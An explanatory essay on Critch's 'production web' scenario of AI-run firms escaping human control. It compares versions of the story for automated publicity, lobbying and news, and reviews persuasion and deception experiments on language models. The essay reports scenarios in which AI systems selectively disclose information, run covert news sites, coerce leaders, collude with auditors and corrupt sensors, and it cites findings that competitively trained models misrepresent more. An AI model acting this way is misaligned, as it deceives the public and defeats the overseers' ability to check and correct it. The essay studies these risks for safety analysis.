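# Automated media, lobbying and public relations in the production web scenario

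## The production web story and its versions

The production web is a hypothetical future in which companies run by artificial intelligence (AI) trade so extensively with one another that they need nothing from other companies, and people can no longer stop them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch published the first versions on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. The scenario is "multipolar", meaning that many powerful AI systems coexist and, in the wording of LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, "no single AI or agent takes over". Critch wanted to show that AI could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine being the cause.

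On the way to such a future, the companies would still answer to boards, shareholders, auditors, regulators, legislators and, through them, the public. Much of what these overseers know about a company comes from its own reports, publicity and lobbying. If software produces all of that, control of communication could help cause a loss of control, in which overseers can no longer stop or redirect the companies, whether or not they know what the companies are doing. The two could also simply happen together. Critch's slow versions of the story contain no automated media or lobbying, and only the fast one has news sites run by software and gifts to homeowners.

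### Version 1a: management first

The story opens with the publication of a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which analyses a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, even when settling conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management jobs at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies adopt it because those that don't fall behind, not because of any law or conspiracy.

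Companies with few people left in the chain respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more creatively, and over time they form a small economy by trading with each other. It includes materials, real estate, construction and utilities companies, along with a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. These industries supply each other's needs, so together they form a "production web" that can run with no outside input. One member then develops an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management software itself. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers and given them very generous retirement packages.

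An observer could loosely describe each company's objective as maximising production in its sector. The true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters, which training tuned to whatever business practices were productive early in the software boom.

The companies then switch to purely digital currencies, because banks run by people slow down every deal. They aren't trying to hide anything, but auditors lose the paper trail they depend on, since the transactions are no longer in any currency that humans manage. Governments struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, and board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". In version 1a, overseers therefore end up badly informed even though no company has made a false statement.

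The courts do not help either, because, as Critch notes, antitrust policy relies on the consumer welfare standard. Antitrust law restricts monopolies and agreements that restrain competition. Under the consumer welfare standard, which has dominated American antitrust since roughly the late 1970s, a court asks whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, chiefly through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Size and power do not count as harms in themselves. It is especially hard to win a case over prices that are too low, because American courts generally require proof that the company sells below its own costs and can expect to recoup the loss later by charging more. The companies in the production web charge low prices because their production costs are low. Output rises and customers pay less, so a court applying this standard would find no harm, even as firms that no one can supervise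 take over the economy.

This link in the story is weaker than the others. The standard governs antitrust, but in Critch's story cheap goods block any case "for liability or harm". Environmental law and negligence law do not depend on what customers paid, so a company that drained a town's water supply would face claims under both however cheap its products were. The legal block holds only if the damage stays hidden or slight until late, or if courts and legislators are unwilling to act against firms that supply so much. Version 1a fits the first possibility, since the physical damage comes at the very end.

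People eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the companies have been pursuing objectives at odds with human survival. But by then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life, and nobody can stop them. The story has passed its point of no return, after which people can no longer stop the firms without suffering more harm than they would accept. Since the companies no longer need to appease anyone, less and less of what they do benefits humans. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and machines do not, dwindle until humans can no longer survive. More honest information could have changed the outcome only if it had reached people before they came to depend on the facilities.

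### What changes in versions 1b, 1c and 1d

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, the reverse of 1a. The first product is a coding assistant that writes software from an engineer's plain-language instructions. Some companies use it to build automated negotiators for their deals. One company in the web later develops the management software that came first in 1a, and the plot is the same from there.

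Version 1c changes the role of banks and governments. Some banks automate and keep the web's business, so there is no move to digital currency. Governments demand more regular and detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract web companies, and their output and exports boom. Countries with strict rules loosen them too, or "fall behind in significance". Some people ask officials to shut the web down and return to an economy centred on humans, but governments find no way to do this short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Disclosure and open protest both fail in this version. In Critch's telling, competition between countries defeats regulation. He does not say whether the companies' reports are truthful or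 whether anyone can check them.

Version 1d, the fast version, describes a "flash economy" that lasts little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away software for automated bargaining, hoping to increase the number of transactions. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are programs that make deals and payments by themselves through self-executing contracts. The DAOs look for profitable business relationships between companies, broker them by email and take a cut. Developers have deployed five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources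 run out. The story ends the same way as the slow versions. Critch takes no position on how fast events could really move. He includes fast stories partly because software makes the largest share of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can specify more of what happens in technical terms.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch told several versions of the story to make a point about causes. He calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

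Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even though different people take the lead at different moments. Someone who wants to keep a single friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that friend alone. Critch suspects that some routes to AI catastrophe are similar, in that correcting or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not avert the outcome, and might even be harder than changing the structure they all operate in.

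He argues that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, detects when a room departs from a set temperature and switches the heating on or off to correct it. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that keeps slow human managers falls behind its rivals and loses customers and trading partners, so it either automates or shrinks. Nobody has to want this result. The process ends in the same place whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether automated rivals replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. For the web to escape control, governments and banks only have to fall behind eventually, no matter which company or AI system outpaces them.

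tkgilbert, the username of Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, put it in terms of roles in a comment. The relation between producers and consumers in a market may explain more than the conduct of any particular firm, so the things to look at are whether monopolies and unions exist, where regulation fits in, and whether regulatory capture is likely, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

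The same post contains a story about war that bears on oversight. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. In one variant, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human delegates watch the output and have public orders to retaliate if they perceive an attack. In both variants, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. The delegates don't prevent this because they act on the faulty system's output. Human oversight does little good if all the overseers' information comes from the system they are supposed to check.

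Critch offers the structural view alongside the usual one, which explains the disaster by agents. On the agent-based view, many systems each played a significant part, and the remedy is to give all of them strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. On the structural view, the cause is the pressure to produce, and the remedy is to lower that pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", but admits that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable. He thinks robust processes can also protect society, and he endorses one proposal of this kind, in which market-like competition would be used to find regulatory solutions to AI risks.

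Under this framework, if competitive pressure drives the process regardless of what companies publish, their publicity and lobbying affect the outcome only to the extent that they strengthen that pressure or stop overseers from relieving it in time.

### The 2023 retelling

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted large-scale risks from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one group, and whether they intend the harm. The production web illustrates their first category, "diffusion of responsibility", in which nobody in particular is accountable for the technology that causes the harm. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People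 were able to step in afterwards and reverse it.

To make a closed industrial loop seem less strange, they also compare it to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and the surrounding sea, needs nothing from people, and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. They illustrate dependence with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees that feed them. These analogies are not evidence for a forecast, but the ants help show how a useful supplier can become impossible to leave.

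The retelling is labelled "Story 1b" but does not correspond to version 1b of 2021. It starts with management software, as 1a did. Each company's objective is now a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. The retelling omits the digital currencies and the consumer welfare standard. Auditors make no progress because the companies leave no accessible records that a human can read. The change from helpful to harmful is so gradual that collective action is hard to start. The ending is also more open. At best, people manage a shutdown and live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine; at worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

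Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI technology spreads while it is still beneficial to its users.
2. People gradually hand control to AI systems, because competition rewards institutions that (a) work faster through internal automation and (b) close deals faster by preferring other fully automated companies as partners.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow or stop the technology.
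4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and they eventually become harmful.

None of the four steps includes deception. Publicity, lobbying and news could matter most at the third step, because people will find it harder to agree on a halt if they disagree about what is happening or like what they hear about it. They could also matter, though less, at the second step, because legislators could slow the handover if someone persuaded them to. The fourth step requires that the companies' operations use up or spoil something people need, since a company with no reason to protect people does not otherwise harm them. The story includes this premise, but the summary omits it.

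### The efficiency objection

Adam Shimi, whose review appears in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, considered Critch's post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios because it shows that a catastrophe does not require one agent to take over the world. He also found some of its assumptions unconvincing. When asked which ones in the thread under the post, he named the assumption, behind almost all the scenarios, that a significant part of the economy always can, and always does, make the most efficient change available. Real companies often don't, because big ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against a change they dislike. Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. Another reader objected to the emphasis on structure and held that the biggest problems do concern agents. This disagreement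 overlaps with a separate dispute over whether the AI systems in the stories are aligned with their owners.

The 2023 retelling partly answers Shimi. Some of its companies insist that human workers must stay integral to the business, and they quickly fall behind because they cannot match their automated competitors on price. But the story stipulates this outcome without explaining why loyal customers, a protected market or a friendly government could not keep such companies in business for decades.

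The objection barely weakens the claim that a web could form, since a web needs only enough automated companies to supply one another, however slowly the rest automate. It is a stronger objection to the later claim that people could not do without the web if it were shut down. If human-run farms, banks and builders survive at higher prices, people can fall back on them, and the point of no return comes later or never. How many survive depends partly on the customer backlash that Shimi mentions, and customers can turn against a change only if they have heard about it and come to dislike it.

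## What each version says about publicity, lobbying and news

The idea that AI-run firms in the production web handle their own publicity, lobbying and news combines elements from different versions of the story. The lobbyists come from a different story by another author.

That story is *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He wrote it some months before posting it on 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post reminded him of it. He called the two stories similar in many ways, but his is not a version of the production web. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on risks from AI, does retell the production web story, adapting it from the 2021 and 2023 texts.

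In the table, "stated" means the author describes the thing happening, and "implied" means the author describes something that suggests it. "Lobbying" means trying to persuade legislators or regulators.

| Version | Publicity | Lobbying | News | Reports to overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b (2021) | Implied at most: companies "appease" people | Absent | Absent | Stated: audits reveal little |
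| 1c (2021) | Implied: companies must explain how they benefit society | Absent, except by citizens against the web | Absent | Stated: regular, detailed reports |
| 1d (2021) | Stated: DAOs pay for projects that improve their image | Absent, but gifts deter opposition | Stated: anonymous sites, selected articles | Absent |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | Stated: decisions bring managers "positive PR" | Absent from the story; present in a comparison before it | Absent | Stated: audits reveal little |
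| Grey and Segerie (2025) | Implied: safety measures kept for show | Implied: companies announce that they will relocate | Absent | Stated: readable reasoning that people cannot follow |
| Christiano (2021), a separate story | Stated: talking points for chief executives | Stated: "ML-enhanced lobbyists" | Implied: automated tutors explain events | Stated: automated audits |

### The slow versions of 2021

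Nothing in version 1a resembles a press office, a lobbyist or a newspaper. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a diagram that Critch says shows "most of" the web's companies, and the 2023 paper has one of "a few industries". Neither diagram is presented as complete, so the lack of a media company in one would prove little. But no media company does anything in the slow versions or in the 2023 story.

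The software in these stories communicates mostly to make deals. The automated negotiators in version 1b bargain with customers and other companies, but getting a good price is different from shaping what the public thinks of the negotiator's owner.

The best support for publicity in version 1a is the word "appease". If the companies eventually have no further need to appease people, they presumably once did, and a reader could take this to include advertising or public relations. But the only things Critch mentions that would keep people content are cheap goods and generous retirement packages, and those might be enough without publicity.

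In version 1c, governments require companies to report on their benefits to society as well as their spending. An auditor can check spending against bank records, but a company can choose which future benefits to mention, so its report could easily turn into publicity. Critch does not describe the companies' answers.

In version 1c, the only people who lobby are citizens who want officials to shut down the production web. No company asks for the looser rules that some countries adopt. A company may have little need to lobby when several countries are competing to attract it.

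### The media plot of version 1d

Automated news appears only in version 1d, where DAOs take a cut of the deals they broker and so profit from anything that makes companies more willing to make deals. Within a week of starting, most of them work out that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, and they obtain computing resources from human companies to experiment with new methods. By day 90, many DAOs can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably and can infer private information. One of them sets up a series of anonymous news sites, whose readers do not know that a DAO runs them, and releases its discoveries there when that suits its strategy.

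Between days 90 and 100, some of the sites leak true information about existing companies. The leaks subtly change the companies' strategic positions and make them more willing to do business with DAOs. Critch gives no example, but suppose a site reveals that a manufacturer's main supplier is about to fail. The manufacturer now urgently needs a replacement, and a DAO that can arrange one could ask for a larger cut. The report is accurate. The DAO gains by selective disclosure (publishing only the true facts that favour it), by choosing when to publish, and by hiding its own interest in the result.

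Other DAOs notice that the method works, and over days 120 to 180 they launch their own anonymous news sites and do more business with companies in every major industry. Few people realise how much of the economy now depends on deals that DAOs have brokered, apart from well-connected executives who talk to one another regularly and government agencies with surveillance powers. Before anyone can organise opposition, the DAOs arrange for companies to mine raw materials and build large, well-defended facilities. Construction begins within the first six months.

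In months 6 to 12, the public becomes the audience. A DAO made rich by the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies and starts building free solar-powered homes, along with robot-operated farms. At first, about 100,000 carpenters, working with robots in teams of ten, build 10,000 houses a day. As more robots replace the carpenters, the rate rises to 100,000 a day by the end of the year.

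In version 1d, house prices fall, which gives existing homeowners a reason to object to the building programme. DAOs give many of them free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses, which Critch says is meant to deter them from "regulatory opposition". These gifts are the closest thing to lobbying in this version, but they go to voters rather than officials.

Other DAOs subsidise the housing project partly as publicity, because it improves the public's view of DAOs in general. Critch does not explain why they all contribute, when each would benefit from the good publicity even if only the others paid. Human firms face the same problem, and trade associations partly solve it by collecting fees from their members. The DAOs are good at bargaining, so they could plausibly reach a similar arrangement.

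During the same months, almost everyone in the world sees news articles that DAOs have selected to reinforce a positive view of the new economy. People generally feel that humanity has "won the lottery". Critch does not say that the DAOs write these articles or that the articles are false, and a DAO could select favourable articles from honest work by human journalists. He also does not say how the DAOs reach almost everyone. Controlling what billions of people read is much harder than running a site that leaks business secrets, and the DAOs would presumably need influence over search engines, social media or large news organisations to do it.

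Some religious leaders, whom the DAOs do not direct, call the DAOs and their products a miracle, which makes opposition even harder to coordinate. Some officials and regulators become worried, but because the DAOs appear beneficial, governments are slower and less coordinated in opposing them than in responding to a pandemic.

At the start of the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has brokered a deal with the leaders of every nuclear-armed country to get rid of nuclear weapons, and people around the world celebrate. Lethal autonomous drones have visited some of the leaders to encourage them to comply. Critch does not say who runs the site or whether its readers learn about the drones. If they don't, this is the most serious case of selective disclosure in the story, because the public is celebrating a deal that some leaders accepted under threat of death.

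Critch doesn't mention any DAO that reports to a board, an auditor or a regulator. Version 1d therefore contains the most about news and almost nothing about formal oversight, while the reverse is true of version 1c.

### The retellings of 2023 and 2025

The version that Critch and Russell published in 2023 no longer includes the news sites, but publicity appears in the first step of the plot. The management software recommends profitable decisions that also bring "positive PR" and networking opportunities for managers. The publicity comes from the decisions themselves, not from press releases or campaigns by the software, and it helps explain why managers would welcome a tool that can do their jobs.

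The companies in this version also have social status as an objective, which gives them a reason to look after their reputations even when this does not raise profits. They could keep doing so after their human managers have left. Critch and Russell do not describe any company acting this way, so the passage supports only a motive for automated publicity.

Before the story begins, the paper discusses political influence in reply to the objection that an industry is too diffuse to threaten the world. People built the fossil fuel industry, yet it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many jurisdictions. The same was true of the tobacco industry for many years. The paper argues that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, and perhaps much faster. On tobacco, it cites a 2019 article by Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell about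 the industry's attempts to control a global system for tracking and tracing its products. Companies that take over a monitoring system can influence what regulators know as well as what regulators decide.

The comparison gives a reason to expect AI companies to lobby, since companies run by people already do. But the story that follows includes no lobbyists. Instead, leaders in "more conservative jurisdictions" lose track of how the companies produce so much.

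Critch and Russell also suggest that companies could be required to produce auditable reports on their use of computing and communications resources, as they already do for money and controlled substances. Even if every report were honest, one or more institutions would still need to combine them into a worldwide view, because the interaction of many companies could produce a harmful pattern that none of them could notice.

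Communication plays a larger part in other stories in the same paper than in the production web story. In "The Corrupt Mediator", governments use software to negotiate laws and treaties with their neighbours. The software learns to maximise how much they use it, so it settles short-term disputes while making the agreements so complex that the governments come to depend on it for their foreign affairs. In "Harmful A/B Testing", a technology company's automated system tests changes to its product and gains users by causing problems that only the company's tools can solve. An employee persuades an outside non-profit to audit the company, but the system is too opaque to analyse and the audit finds no fault. Neither story involves a production web, so neither is evidence of what happens in one.

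Governments come under more pressure in Grey and Segerie's retelling. Several countries pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. The AI systems managing the companies decide that this would make the companies less competitive, and announce plans to move them to countries with friendlier rules or turn them into DAOs with no legal home. Other countries immediately offer tax incentives. In the country that tried to regulate, people blame politicians for unemployment and lost tax revenue. An announcement like this can have the same effect as lobbying, because officials learn from it what they will lose by passing a law. It is unclear whether the systems intend that effect, since they may simply plan to leave.

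Human companies in this version also promise to keep a "human in the loop", but these promises quietly turn into measures that make the companies look safe while machines make the decisions. The law requires AI systems to output their reasoning, but people find it harder and harder to understand the data behind it. By the end, most legal and political systems would be unmanageable without the automated systems that gather and present the information they use. Officials then depend on machines for far more than company reports, although Grey and Segerie do not mention any company using this dependence to spread a message.

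### Christiano's companion story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is about outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. People in the story can no longer judge the designs and investments that machine learning systems make, so they judge the systems by results, such as the balance in an account or the safety of a city in a war game. The systems learn to produce good results on whatever people measure.

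Early on, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it to make everything look fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems when someone later corrects an audit, adding satellites and other independent sources, and auditing the auditors. This works for a while, because the penalty for a lie that someone eventually discovers outweighs what the system gains from it.

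The passages on publicity and lobbying describe a period when the economy is becoming too complicated for people to follow. Human chief executives mainly decide what to delegate to ML, and they can talk as if they understand their businesses only because ML assistants supply their talking points. Christiano does not say whether the executives are speaking to the public, their boards or regulators. Listeners may not realise that software supplied the explanation, and the executive may be no better informed than they are.

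Regulation fails in some fields because people work around unchanged rules, in others because corruption is endemic, and in others because regulators adopt new policies pushed by "ML-enhanced lobbyists". This is the story's only mention of lobbyists. Christiano does not say who employs them, and "enhanced" suggests human lobbyists with better tools rather than companies that lobby without human involvement.

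Powerful ML tutors tell people what is happening in the world and help them understand it, but they cannot keep up with the speed of change. The story has no automated news sites. It does have watchdogs, which for a time can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Eventually people can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Some automated auditors always report that nothing is wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way people understand.

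At the end, machines break into the sensors, disrupt communications, and replace the data used for training with "images of optimal news forever". "News" here means the readings that show AI systems how well they are doing, so the passage does not describe a takeover of the press. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

False or useless reports are central to Christiano's plot but not to Critch's slow versions. Christiano's systems are trying to make things look good, which leads them to corrupt the evidence. Critch's companies are trying to produce, and their overseers lose track mainly because production has become fast and opaque. Christiano also chose to imagine a society that handles AI more competently than he expected. He thought a messier world was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and steal from people much earlier.

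### How much of the summary holds up

The claim about news is accurate only for version 1d, where the publishers are DAOs rather than the companies in Critch's slow versions. The claim about publicity fits more versions. DAOs pay for publicity in version 1d, managers gain from it in the 2023 story, and chief executives rely on ML for their talking points in Christiano's story. But only the DAOs clearly run their own publicity effort.

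Automated lobbying has the weakest support in the texts. No company or DAO in Critch's own stories lobbies a legislator or regulator, and the oil and tobacco comparison is an argument about what an AI industry might do. The AI-assisted lobbyists come from Christiano. The claim that overseers receive information they cannot use has more support than any claim about media or lobbying, since it appears in version 1a, both retellings and Christiano's story.

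## Public relations written to win approval

Critch does not explain how the DAOs in version 1d become good at publicity, but trial and error would be enough. A company's system drafts several versions of a message, tests which one gets the best response from people, and bases the next drafts on it. Advertisers already test messages this way. An automated system can test continuously, and it can also train its language model on the winners so that later first drafts resemble them.

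Suppose a company has slow customer support and its public relations system drafts ten announcements about it. One promises "help at any hour", which is true only because a chatbot answers at night. Readers like that draft best, so the system bases the next ten on the same promise, and the most popular of those doesn't mention the chatbot. Nobody at the company decided to mislead anyone. The system measures only how readers respond, so it would have kept more candid wording if they had preferred it. The company could improve that response by speeding up its support or by describing it more appealingly, and new wording costs much less.

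The approval may still be deserved. People can tell whether a house is warm or whether someone answered the phone, and a company that exaggerates about such things will probably see its ratings fall later. People have much more trouble judging whether a group of companies could carry on without any human supplier, or whether a factory will spoil the local water in ten years. Messages about those subjects can become more persuasive without any change in the companies' conduct.

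Competition spreads this method just as it spreads management software in version 1a. A company that publishes its first honest draft loses some customers to a rival that tests a hundred drafts and publishes the best one, so it either copies the rival or shrinks. Once every company tests its messages, none has an advantage, but a company that stops testing still loses customers.

### The experiment behind "Moloch's Bargain"

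El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a version of this process on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. There were three tasks:

- In the sales task, a model wrote a one-paragraph pitch for an electronics product, working from its Amazon description.
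- In the election task, it wrote a short campaign speech from a candidate's biography.
- In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article, aiming for as many likes as possible.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source material.

The audience was also software. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote thoughts about them and picked one.

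El and Zou trained the models with two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for the same item, the audience votes, and the model trains only on the winning message and the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. If *a* is the product description and *m* the winning message, rejection fine-tuning maximises the average of log π(*m* | *a*), where π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *m* when given *a*. Text feedback adds a similar term for each of the 20 sets of audience thoughts. Neither formula includes a term for whether *m* is true, so truthfulness depends on the prompt, the model's earlier training and the audience's preferences.

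The table shows the results for deception. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of its contests against the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie. The last three columns give the percentage of messages that a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, flagged.

| Task and model | Gain, rejection fine-tuning | Gain, text feedback | What GPT-4o flagged | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
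|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 | Figures not in the source | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 | Figures not in the source | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 | Figures not in the source | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
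| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 | Figures not in the source | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou also found more populist language in the speeches after training, up from 27% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became more common but stayed below 2%. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more contests after training but contained fewer invented figures.

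The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated measurements. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain with the other model's harms.

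Sales is the task closest to corporate publicity, and it supports the argument least. The number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose by more than half, from roughly 9 in 1,024 to 15, yet Qwen won almost no extra customers. Llama won many more customers with hardly any extra misrepresentation. Success and deception rose together most clearly for Qwen on social media, where posts with invented figures nearly tripled. Even there, "disinformation" is a strong word, because GPT-4o was checking only whether a message contained any number missing from its source. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

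The experiment gives some support to the claim about competition. When the two trained versions of a model competed with each other, the one trained with text feedback beat the one trained with rejection fine-tuning by an average of only 0.19 points in sales, 1.16 in elections and 1.55 on social media. Most of the advantage each had over the untrained model disappeared, but the changes in their messages remained.

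### How far to trust a simulated audience

El and Zou tested one of their simulated results on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the published figure understates the uncertainty. The test with people covered only one task and one model, and it does not show that people preferred the deceptive descriptions in particular.

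Results were more mixed with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood, with no life story. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, and misrepresentation and populism still increased on average. But the average change in invented election figures was zero and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so how much deception a model learns evidently depends on who is judging it.

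Neither audience could return a disappointing product, warn a friend or look up a death toll. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may punish fabrication, which would weaken the effect. They also argue that simulated customers would be a realistic test if AI agents did the shopping. In the production web, AI agents would do most of it. But boards, regulators and voters would still be human, and their approval would keep the companies free to operate.

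### How persuasive AI systems are with people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

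AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points more than the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers finished 5.9 points behind the AI systems. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at each point, but they did not improve significantly.

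The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters only when it was held to human limits on length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

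In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The findings on accuracy are more worrying than the margin of victory if a company selects its messages by approval. The same team's 2025 experiments had already linked persuasion to the number of checkable claims. In the new data, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. Participants seemed unable to tell the difference, since the share of false claims barely correlated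 with their sense that their partner had made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI system can therefore persuade without lying, but its audience does little to discourage it from lying. A company could fill a conversation with good facts if it had plenty, but it would gain by inventing more if it had few.

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave. A company would therefore have to keep talking to people, though Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would maintain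 the effect or add to it.

Corporate publicity also differs from these conversations because participants were paid to spend several minutes with one partner, while people who read press releases are not paid to do so. People may react differently to a company defending its own record than to a stranger with a view on public policy.

### How much publicity AI already writes

Companies already commonly use AI for the first step of the process, drafting. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimated the overall share of text that came from AI on each distribution service, without classifying individual releases. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the method gave 2–3%, which must be false positives. By December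 2023, the estimate had reached 24.3% on Newswire and 16.4% on PR Newswire. Both estimates then stayed level until September 2024. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had stopped adopting AI or newer models had become harder to detect.

Later figures suggest that growth resumed. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, about double the rate a year earlier. Aerts was writing for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used to produce the figure. The 48% is not directly comparable to the earlier 16.4%, because it presumably includes any release with even one AI-written passage, whereas Liang and colleagues estimated a share of the text. The doubling within a year is better evidence of growth, provided the detector did not change much in between.

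The wider web shows a similar trend. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the errors of two detectors. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before, and was higher on commercial sites than on government or university ones. Without correction, one of the detectors, an open version of Pangram's, gave a substantially higher figure for the years before ChatGPT, which is a reason to treat raw counts with care.

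People may still run a company's publicity even when AI writes the text. Muck Rack (2026), which sells software to public relations teams, surveyed 564 professionals in December 2025 and found that 76% used generative AI. Only 12% of those users had AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and 90% would be more comfortable with agents if a human had to approve their work. Meltwater's *2026 State of PR Report* (2026) found that over 90% of teams used generative AI, but only 13% called it highly integrated.

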